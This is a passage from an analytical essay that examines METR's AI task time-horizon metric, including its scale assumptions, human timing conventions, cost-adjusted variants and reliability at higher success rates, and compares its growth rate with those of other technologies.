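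The agents' results cannot reveal which power is right. Kwa and colleagues define the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the human time t, and their curve gives an agent with horizon h a success probability of σ(β(ln h − ln t)). If one raises h and t to the power a and divides β by a, the new factors cancel:

(β/a)(a ln h − a ln t) = β(ln h − ln t).

A square-root scale would fit METR's data exactly as well as minutes do, because every predicted probability stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 59 minutes and a β of 1.01, which gives it a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task. On the square-root scale, its horizon is 7.7, the task's length is 11.0 and β is 2.02, which also gives 33%.

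Stevens ends his article with a test for such cases. If a scale still serves its purpose after its values are squared or cubed, it is not even an interval scale. By this test, the horizon is not an interval scale of ability, although it preserves more than the order of the agents. Equal ratios stay equal when all the values are raised to the same power, so exponential growth remains exponential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevens later recognized scales of this type as logarithmic interval scales. On such a scale, exponential growth is a meaningful finding, but k is known only up to a constant factor.

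Nguyen and Fithian illustrate this, though they don't describe it in these terms. They estimated each agent's ability from its successes and failures, using a model that doesn't assume difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. These "Rasch abilities", named after a standard model of how people perform on tests, have no natural zero or unit. To plot them on METR's chart, Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched them to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The two sets of points were then almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. This is good evidence that the exponential shape does not come from METR's assumption of a linear relationship. But the stretch plays the role of the power a, and they chose it to fit the horizons.

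One could try to fix the power by measuring performance as the odds of success on a given task. Doubling the horizon multiplies these odds by 2^β. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies a β between 0.77 and 1. The long-run AI rate in odds is then between 0.92 and 1.19, still slightly above the rate for DNA sequencing. However, β depends on the tasks as well as the agents. The more tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the flatter the curve and the lower this rate. Lewis makes a similar point about Elo ratings, which provide a real scale of players' chances of beating one another, but one that has no meaning outside the contest.

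### Where the relation bends

A single power may not apply across the whole range of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with human time on tasks that take people less than 2 minutes or more than 30, but hardly changes in between, where the power is close to zero.

The bend distorts METR's growth rate only slightly. METR's curve assumes a straight relation, and its estimate for each agent draws on tasks of every length, so the published horizons still track the agents' abilities through the flat stretch. However, a published horizon of five minutes may not be the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that such estimates measure Rasch ability and should not be called time horizons. They also see no reason why the straight relation should continue beyond about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. Difficulty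 could level off there or rise more steeply.

An AI system's time horizon can also become infinite while its ability is still finite. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system with at least a 50% chance of success at everything experts do would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. Before reaching that point, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially, even if the system's underlying ability improved at a steady pace. Measures for other technologies, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, do not become infinite at an ordinary level of quality.

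### Whose time counts

Much like Mach's liquids, two groups of people timed by METR can agree on which tasks are longer but disagree greatly about how much longer. In METR's test on issues from its own code repository, three issues took a maintainer five minutes each, while contractors needed between 69 and 93 minutes. A fourth issue took the maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113. The fourth issue therefore took four times as long as the others for maintainers, but only about 1.4 times as long for contractors. If contractors' time is proportional to a power of maintainers' time, the exponent is about 0.25. Four issues are far too few for a reliable estimate, especially as the contractor's solution to the longest one needed further changes.

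SWE-bench Verified provides more evidence. Its task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer who knows the code would take. Kwa and colleagues checked these estimates by having contractors attempt six of the problems. Those in the shortest group had an estimated length of 3.9 minutes but took contractors 33 minutes on average. Those in a longer group had an estimated length of 120 minutes and took 132. The longer problems were 31 times as long as the shortest ones by the estimates, but only four times as long by the contractors' times. Raising the estimated ratio to the power 0.40 gives the contractors' ratio.

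This explains much of the gap between the 2024 doubling times on SWE-bench Verified (70 days, a k of 3.6) and on METR's own tasks (143 days, a k of 1.8). From Claude 3 Opus to OpenAI's o1, the horizon grew from 0.8 to 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, a factor of 62, but only from 6.4 to 39 minutes on METR's tasks, a factor of six. The tasks and the people both differ, so the human times can't be assumed to explain the whole gap. Still, two reasonable ways of timing people gave growth rates that differed by a factor of two, about as much as taking the square root of the horizons would change them.

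Here, timing people who know the code makes AI progress look faster, so using their times does not necessarily weaken AI's lead. Contractors' times predict the agents' success better, which is some reason to prefer them. One repository issue, for example, required simple comments in ten Python files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. The contractor's time better describes the task the agents faced. Using contractors' times makes the horizon a better predictor, but it doesn't show that difficulty is proportional to those times.

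Even the zero point is partly a matter of convention. On METR's shortest tasks, the clock starts after the person has read the general instructions. On longer ones, reading time counts towards the total and can take up half of a ten-minute task. Subtracting five minutes of this overhead from both a ten-minute task and a five-hour task raises the ratio of their lengths from 30 to 59. Growth between them then rises from 4.9 to 5.9 doublings, and k rises by 20%.

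Other choices affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. According to METR (2026), conventions such as the skill level of the people timed could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25%.

Random errors in the times also have a limited effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore probably too long on average, since tasks with large upward errors tend to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best agents' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026,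 had a horizon of about 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings above the first GPT-4. A 30% cut would leave 7.2 doublings and lower k by about 7%, a much smaller effect than that of the choice of people to time.

### Different fields of work

Tasks that take people the same time can also differ in difficulty for AI across fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed just over 40%. However, models could already find information in texts that would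 take most people days to read.

These gaps would not affect a comparison of growth rates if the horizon grew at the same rate in every field, and METR reports similar exponential trends in the fields it has studied. A more serious problem is that human time hardly predicts success in some fields, so even a correctly calculated horizon has little meaning there. Nguyen and Fithian cite as examples METR's work on understanding videos and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

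*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It sensibly treats a model's horizon as a useful summary of results on one benchmark, dependent on the human baseline and the type of task, rather than a universal constant of the model.

### Whether tasks add up as lengths do

The physicist Norman Campbell, who sat on the committee that debated sensation, thought that the basic measurements of science must rest on a physical form of addition. One can lay rods end to end, pile up weights or connect resistors in series, and the measured amounts add up. Solar modules meet this standard, since ten one-watt modules supply ten watts.

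Tasks cannot be added together the way periods of work can, which is why METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Similarly, ten agents with one-hour horizons are not equivalent to one agent with a ten-hour horizon, unless someone can split the ten-hour task into independent parts.

There is one situation in which human time would behave more like a length. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of human work, its probability of success would fall as

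p = exp(−λt),

where λ is the error rate. Its chance of completing two tasks in a row would then equal its chance of completing one task of their combined length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* tried a curve of this form and found that it ranked models much as METR's method does and gave horizons of a similar order of magnitude.

METR's tasks fit a constant error rate less well. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), but it is actually between a quarter and a sixth. According to its fitted curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has about a 25% chance of completing two one-hour tasks in a row but a 33% chance of completing one two-hour task. This could mean that agents make fewer errors per minute on long tasks. But the same pattern would appear if the error rate were constant within each task and higher for some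 tasks than others, because averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens the curve.

Attributes that cannot be physically added can still be measured. Stevens thought that theorists overrated physical addition, and noted that with three suitable balances one could make a set of standard weights without putting two in the same pan. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed mathematically how to measure two attributes from their joint effect, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas from its volume. An agent's success is likewise a joint effect of its ability and the task's difficulty, so one could in principle measure both this way. However, Luce and Tukey's method yields interval scales, and an interval scale of ability again leaves k undetermined.

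### Keeping the unit the same over time

The units used to measure other technologies are also imperfect. Nagy and colleagues required a functional unit that stayed the same throughout the record, but Farmer and Lafond admit that many of their own series do not really have one.

Human time does well on one part of this test because METR compares all the agents with the same recorded times. The minutes assigned to a task do not change when a newer model attempts it. The unit changes only when METR revises the tasks or their times, as it did in January 2026, and then it changes for every model METR measures again.

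The source of the human times nevertheless changes with task length, from employees' times for the shortest tasks to contractors' times and then mostly researchers' estimates for the longest. The rules on AI tools also differed. People who attempted the eight-hour machine learning problems could use them, whereas Kwa and colleagues excluded attempts at the HCAST tasks in which people had used them against the rules. As programmers come to rely on AI, they will accomplish more in an hour. If people were timed on the same task again in a few years, they could finish it faster, which would lower the measured horizon of an agent that had not changed. Measurements over a long period would therefore have to hold constant the tools people use as well as their skills.

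Extending the scale to longer tasks is also difficult. A reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to collect. The reply predicts that the effort will grow exponentially for longer tasks while their validity falls, partly because most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid new human studies by estimating difficulty from models' results and converting it into human time. This would make long tasks easier to label, but the conversion relies on earlier human times, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

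### The case for human time

Human time has a clear meaning that most measures of AI lack. Zero minutes means no work, and two hours of labour normally cost an employer twice as much as one. METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues value an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a typical salary at Google, so the labour for a two-hour task costs $287 and for a four-hour task $574. If the question is how much labour goes into the largest task an agent can take over, the power has to be 1, and the k of 1.19 is exactly right. (The agent's own cost is a separate matter.)

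The economic argument applies to a single task, not to an agent's total value. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Higher pay also does not always mean a harder task. OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. METR's researcher wrote that he still did not know why.

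Physical measures also involve a choice of power. For example, we can measure progress in transistors by their width or by the number that fit in a given area. If the width of the smallest detail a medical scanner can show halves every five years, its resolution per millimetre improves at 0.14 a year, but its resolution per cubic millimetre improves at 0.42. It would therefore be unfair to reject the horizon just because someone had to choose its scale.

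Anyone can see whether a resolution is per millimetre or per cubic millimetre and convert exactly between the two, and a buyer can decide which one matters. But no such formula converts human time into difficulty for an AI agent, and researchers have no independent scale of difficulty from which to derive one.

### Critics of the horizon and METR's replies

Lewis sets a demanding standard by requiring an interval scale of ability before anyone judges how fast AI is improving. He accepts that a model with a higher score is usually better, but thinks this ordering cannot show how fast progress is. He is right that no one has found an interval scale for general ability. But his conclusion is too strong for narrower questions where human time is a suitable unit, such as how much more human labour the longest software tasks AI can complete would require now than in the past.

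Other critics question the evidence behind the numbers or how people use them. *How to game the METR plot* objects that in 2025, when the best agents had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. It argues that 14 tasks are far too few to support claims about the pace of AI progress or the rivalry between the United States and China. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the way people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

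In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors answered such criticisms on METR's website. He agreed that people overstate the precision of the measurements, and said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also agreed that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. But he stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, which he considered more important than any one model's horizon.

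His main argument is that METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that depend on task length would have little effect on the doubling time. This is fair for the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, and if the longest tasks were really half their recorded length, the total would fall by one doubling, or 7.5%. The argument is weaker for recent growth. On the newer tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is six doublings, so the same error would remove 17% of them. He also mentions a colleague's similar concern that errors in the lengths of long tasks, few of which have human completion times, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

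Neither side's arguments about sample size settle whether twice as many minutes represent twice the performance. More tasks and better timing would only make the estimate of the horizon in contractors' minutes more precise.

### Which statements survive a change of scale

The table sorts some typical claims by which changes to the scale leave them true. Taking the square root of every horizon is one example of changing the power. The last column covers any change that keeps the horizons in the same order, even if it stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

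| Claim | Change of unit | Change of power | Any change that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 has a longer horizon than Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| An agent first reached a one-hour horizon in early 2025 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The horizon has grown exponentially | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| The horizon has grown 1.5 times as fast since 2023 as since 2019 | Survives | Survives | Fails |
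| GPT-5's horizon is 3.6 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| The horizon's k is 1.4 times that of DNA sequencing | Survives | Fails | Fails |

The power to which human time is raised does not affect the claim about growth since 2023, because that claim compares two rates from the AI series, and the power multiplies both and cancels. In the comparison with DNA sequencing, the power multiplies only the AI rate. The AI rate is therefore 1.4 to 2.8 times the sequencing rate only if performance is proportional to human time, and a different power could even change which rate is higher.

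AI's lead over most other technologies is much safer. In Farmer and Lafond's collection, 48 of the 53 technologies improve at 0.12 a year or less. The long-run AI rate would fall to 0.12 only if the power were about 0.10. The horizon's growth from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300, would then be only a 2.3-fold improvement. Measurement theory does not rule this out, but few people would accept that a two-hour programming task is only 2.3 times as difficult as choosing a file name from a list.

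Dates are the most useful thing we can take from the horizon without deciding which power of human time measures performance. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones directly instead of reducing them to a score. Forecasting when the fitted line will reach a milestone is similar, because changing the power changes the line and the target together. If the horizon was 27 hours in November 2026 and continues to double every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, around September 2027. Someone who measured the same agents by the square root of human time would forecast the same month.

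## Cost and reliability, which the horizon leaves out

A forecast of when agents will complete month-long tasks does not cover what each attempt will cost or how likely it is to fail. Measures of many other technologies include cost, so a fair comparison needs an AI measure that does too. The best evidence suggests that agents have not become more expensive relative to the people whose work they do, in which case including cost changes their growth rate little. The effect of requiring a higher success rate is less clear. Horizons at 80% success grew as fast as horizons at 50% until early 2025, but nobody has measured them at 99%.

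### A measure with no divisor

Nine of the 30 figures of merit in Triulzi and Magee's collection have price in the denominator, and another eight have mass or volume. Farmer and Lafond's rates all describe the price of one unit. The task horizon isn't divided by price, mass or volume, so an agent that completes a two-hour task for $1,000 has the same horizon as one that completes it for $1.

Measures of some older technologies also leave out cost. Triulzi and Magee measure wireless transmission in kilobits per second, memory chips and processors in transistors per die (a single piece of silicon), and LEDs in lumens per lamp. All four are among the eight fastest-improving of the 30 domains. That is probably largely because electronics improves quickly anyway, but leaving out cost may also raise the rates, as it does for the power lines that Koh and Magee studied.

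DNA sequencing (k = 0.84) and optical data transmission (0.651), the two technologies closest to the task horizon in the ranking, are both measured per dollar. Wireless transmission (0.504) is the fastest-improving technology whose measure does not include price, mass or volume. The long-run AI rate of 1.19 is 2.4 times as high, so AI's lead is larger when neither measure includes cost. Comparing AI with DNA sequencing on the same basis would require a version of the task horizon that includes cost.

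### Hours of work per dollar

One such version is the amount of human work an agent completes per dollar. If h is the horizon and C is the cost of one attempt at a task of that length, this is h/C. Rates subtract when one quantity divides another, so

k of h/C = k of h − k of C.

The table applies this to the seven-month doubling time.

| Cost of an attempt at the horizon | k of cost | k of hours per dollar | Hours per dollar |
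|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | −0.69 | 1.88 | Double every 4.4 months |
| Stays the same | 0 | 1.19 | Double every 7 months |
| Doubles every year | 0.69 | 0.50 | Double every 17 months |
| Triples every year | 1.10 | 0.09 | Double every 7.7 years |
| Quadruples every year | 1.39 | −0.20 | Halve every 3.5 years |

At the long-run rate of horizon growth, AI agents would improve about as fast as solar modules if the cost of an attempt tripled every year. They would stay ahead of DNA sequencing only if the cost rose by less than 42% a year. At the rate since 2023 (1.94), the cost could almost triple every year and agents would still stay ahead of DNA sequencing.

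Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, calculates what agents cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He uses a chart, published by METR with its GPT-5 results, that shows the horizon each agent reaches as its budget increases. He divides the cost of a task at the agent's horizon by the time the task takes a human, and calls the result the agent's "hourly" cost. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, or $525 per attempt. GPT-5 cost $120 an hour at two hours, or $240 per attempt. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew by a third, while hours of work per dollar grew 2.9-fold. METR had estimated both models' prices from those of an older model, but an error common to both would cancel out of this ratio.

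### The longest task for a fixed budget

Another option is to measure how long a task the agent can complete on a fixed budget. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or roughly $10 per attempt. Two-hour tasks were 2.7 times as long but took about 25 times as much money. A developer could therefore add 1.4 doublings to the horizon, equal to ten months of progress at the long-run rate, by letting the same model spend more.

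Over this stretch, GPT-5's horizon grows as spending raised to the power ln 2.67 / ln 24.6 = 0.31. Suppose that this holds for other agents and that spending per attempt triples every year. The extra spending then contributes 0.31 × 1.10 = 0.34 to the growth of the horizon, and for a fixed budget

k = 1.19 − 0.34 = 0.85.

That is almost exactly the rate of DNA sequencing. The same tripling would cut the growth of hours per dollar to 0.09, because that measure counts all the money the agent needs for the longest tasks, where extra spending achieves least. Under the fixed-budget measure, the agent can stop at a shorter task.

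The horizon at a fixed budget grows faster than the raw horizon when newer agents reach the frontier for less money. With $240, GPT-5 could reach two hours, but o3 would have fallen short of its full 1.5 hours. The raw horizon grew by one third from o3 to GPT-5, so the horizon at that budget grew by more than one third.

### What agents cost at their horizon

METR's total spending cannot show how costs have changed, because METR keeps running an agent until its performance stops improving, and sometimes well beyond that. Ord therefore looked for two points on each agent's cost curve. The first is the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest. This cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The second is the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

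Agents with longer horizons had higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that the METR trend depends partly on unsustainable spending. He cautions that the chart covers few models, that he did not plot costs against release dates, and that the high prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that could be several times too large.

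A more basic problem is that the chart's budget is a limit for each task, and most tasks use much less. The limit has to cover tasks longer than the agent's horizon, which are the most expensive, because the horizon also depends on the agent's successes at them. Dividing that limit by the shorter horizon overstates the cost of typical work.

METR's public data support this objection. They record how much text each run used, and at market prices GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Successful runs near each model's horizon cost around 3% of the human cost, and that share has not increased as horizons have grown. Limiting agents to 1/32 of the human cost leaves the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at about three months, the same as with no limit. These figures probably understate costs, since agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given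 length, and some reasoning models' failed attempts are expensive. But this bias affects the trend only if it has changed over time.

The actual cost of runs is better evidence of hours per dollar than the budget limit is. It implies that the cost of an attempt has grown about as fast as the cost of the human labour it replaces, which is proportional to task length. By the formula above, hours of work per dollar would then have hardly grown, even though the horizon doubled every few months.

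This result follows from measuring each agent at its own frontier, where the newer agent does longer tasks at the same price per hour. Sequencing a genome is the same task every year, so the closest equivalent to its price would be the price of an agent completing one particular task each year. The 1/32 limit is a partial substitute, since it holds the price per hour constant and measures how much longer the tasks become. On that measure, agents still improve at a k of about 2.5 to 2.8, far above the k for DNA sequencing.

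Any single price for an agent is a rough average. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran the same coding agent four times on each problem, and the most expensive run generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. It also found that spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which was highest in runs of intermediate cost and then levelled off.

### A horizon measured in dollars

METR has also proposed a measure that includes cost, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person is better value above it. The budget includes human labour, the agent's running costs and the computing power for experiments.

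METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates both suggested that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave several AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort over the whole contest.

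These results cannot yet provide an improvement rate. The rate k cannot be calculated for growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.8, because a horizon of $0 has no logarithm. The measure can also fail at the top of the scale. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at experimental research, priced people at $119 an hour and graphics processors at $2.50. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the people at lower cost at every budget tested, so the two cost curves never crossed and the expenditure horizon was undefined.

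### From a 50% to an 80% success rate

METR's logistic curve also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Solving it for the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p gives

t_p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For an 80% success rate, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so

t₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β).

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixth if β is 0.77. Taking logarithms shows how the two grow:

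ln t₈₀ = ln h − 1.39/β.

If β stays constant, so does the last term, and both horizons double at the same pace. If newer agents have flatter curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly. For example, if β fell from 1 to 0.8 over one year, that year's growth rate would be 0.35 lower.

Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, so β had no clear trend up to early 2025. The horizons METR published for later models suggest that β then fell. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. The values of β come from the formula.

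| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 minutes | about 30 minutes | about 10 | about 0.6 |

Between the first and last of these models, released nine months apart, the 50% horizon doubled 2.3 times and the 80% horizon only once. The corresponding k values are 2.1 and 0.9. If this continued, AI's large recent lead over DNA sequencing in rate of improvement would almost disappear at an 80% success rate.

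However, β is hard to estimate for a single model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's original data with slightly different rules and found a β of 1.11 for GPT-5. That would make its 50% horizon about 3.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, instead of 5.5 times. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single β for all agents predicts results better, which also suggests that most of the differences in β between models are noise. The apparent slowdown at 80% is therefore weak evidence, especially given Claude Opus 4.5's wide confidence interval.

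The 80% horizon also depends on whether it is calculated for a task of typical difficulty or averaged over easy and hard tasks, which gives a flatter curve. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss found that this choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

### A constant rate of failure

The simplest explanation for why agents fail at longer tasks is a constant error rate per minute of human work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares this to radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. The chance of success is

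p = 2^(−t/h),

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for t gives

t_p = h × ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Because these ratios are fixed, all the horizons double at the same rate. Reaching a given task length at 99% reliability takes 6.1 more doublings than reaching it at 50%, or about three and a half years at one doubling every seven months.

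Ord fitted this curve to six agents' results. It matched the data about as well as METR's curve overall, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. He compared the fits by eye, without a formal test. The curve fitted people's results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, from which the curve predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting mistakes, or the data may combine people of very different ability.

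In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used the Weibull curve,

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ sets how the risk changes. The risk per minute is constant if κ is 1 and falls during a task if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. At the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

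Zhao shows that such a fit cannot establish that the risk falls as a task goes on, because a mix of easy and hard tasks also flattens the curve. Repeated runs are a better test. If the risk stays constant during each task, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds at tasks twice as long, because both cases require the same number of minutes without a fatal mistake.

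In METR's newer data, the two-run success rate of a typical model matched the single-run rate at tasks only about 1.6 times as long. This suggests that the risk rises during a task, or that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. But the test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results for the strongest models in the newer data were consistent with a constant risk.

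### Why nobody publishes 99% horizons

Curves that agree fairly well at 50% and 80% success rates can differ greatly at 99%. The table applies four such curves to the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for the best public models.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.77 | 4.5 hours | 4 minutes |
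| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of two, and the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. Hamilton fitted the Weibull and logistic curves to the same data. The logistic curve fitted only slightly better, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was 20 times shorter. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

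METR does not report horizons at success rates as high as 99% because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Such tasks are hard to design and to time accurately, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 independent tasks with no failures, and METR's whole set has 228.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so close. That is reasonable if the curve keeps its shape, but changes in shape affect the 99% horizon far more than the 80% horizon. If β falls from 1 to 0.8, the 80% horizon shortens by a factor of 1.4 and the 99% horizon by a factor of 3.2.

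Reliability on real work may be much lower than METR's tasks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend. The 80% horizons on the companies' own work were 33 and 41 times shorter than the estimates, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. The comparison is indirect because Naam converted the models' scores on a broader index into METR horizons. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible as stated, and if a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Still, the slower growth is a reason not to apply METR's improvement rate to everyday research work.

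### The cost of a success

Cost and reliability combine when a buyer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Agent economics* uses Ord's constant failure rate to estimate how long a task can be before an agent costs more than a person. If an attempt costs c per hour of human work and succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h), the average cost of one success is

c × t × 2^(t/h).

A person paid w an hour costs w × t, so the agent is cheaper as long as

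t < h × log₂(w/c).

An agent that costs an eighth as much per hour as a person is cheaper for tasks up to three times as long as its horizon. Halving its price raises that limit only to four times its horizon. *Agent economics* concludes that lower prices hardly help and that agents need longer horizons to take over long tasks.

This conclusion depends heavily on the constant failure rate. With METR's curve and a β of 1, the average number of attempts per success is 1 + t/h, and the limit becomes

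t < h × (w/c − 1).

The same agent is then cheaper for tasks up to seven times its horizon, and halving its price extends this to 15 times. Both formulas also assume that a buyer can recognize failures at no cost and that each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier attempts. But the agents METR tested usually succeed every time or fail every time on a given task, so paying for more attempts often doesn't help.

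## Checking the result against other measures

The fast growth of the task horizon could result from METR's choice of tasks, or from using human time as the unit, and not hold for AI agents in general. Horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but at rates ranging from about 0.4 to well over 2 a year, and the slowest grew more slowly than DNA sequencing improved (0.84). An index of AI capability that uses no human times shows steady progress that sped up in 2024, but it cannot give a growth rate to compare with another technology's. Economic histories of computing and lighting also start from human work, but they do give such rates because they count units of output, which most agent tasks lack.

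### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the horizon method to existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, and to data on Tesla's self-driving software. Public results often give only one overall percentage per model, which is not enough to determine both the horizon h and the steepness β. In those cases, METR assumes the average steepness from its own tasks, where doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and finds the horizon that would produce the model's overall score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gives horizons within 25% of the full method's.

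On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months (a k of 1.4 to 4.2). Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were far shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar pace.

The self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months (k = 0.42). That rate would rank fifth in Farmer and Lafond's collection, between computer memory (0.45) and laser diodes (0.36).

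Most of these human times are less reliable than those for METR's software tasks. For the science questions, METR averaged two experts' estimates. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, it divided the length of recorded demonstrations by people's 72% success rate. Thomas Kwa, one of METR's researchers, timed himself on 28 problems from a mathematics benchmark and solved 24. For competitive programming, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, roughly how long such problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

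The fastest growth METR reports for a single benchmark, a doubling about every three months on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, depends heavily on assumptions about how long the questions take. Kwa assumed that the longest of the contest's 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest. He then adjusted the times for the chance that a strong contestant solves each question, which he put at 98% for the first and 10% for the last. If the last question is also the longest and the adjustment divides time by success rate, the longest task becomes 49 times as long as the shortest instead of 5 times, a range of 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3. Without the adjustment, the doubling time would then be roughly seven months. METR does not make this adjustment for its software tasks, so the AIME and software growth rates are not directly comparable.

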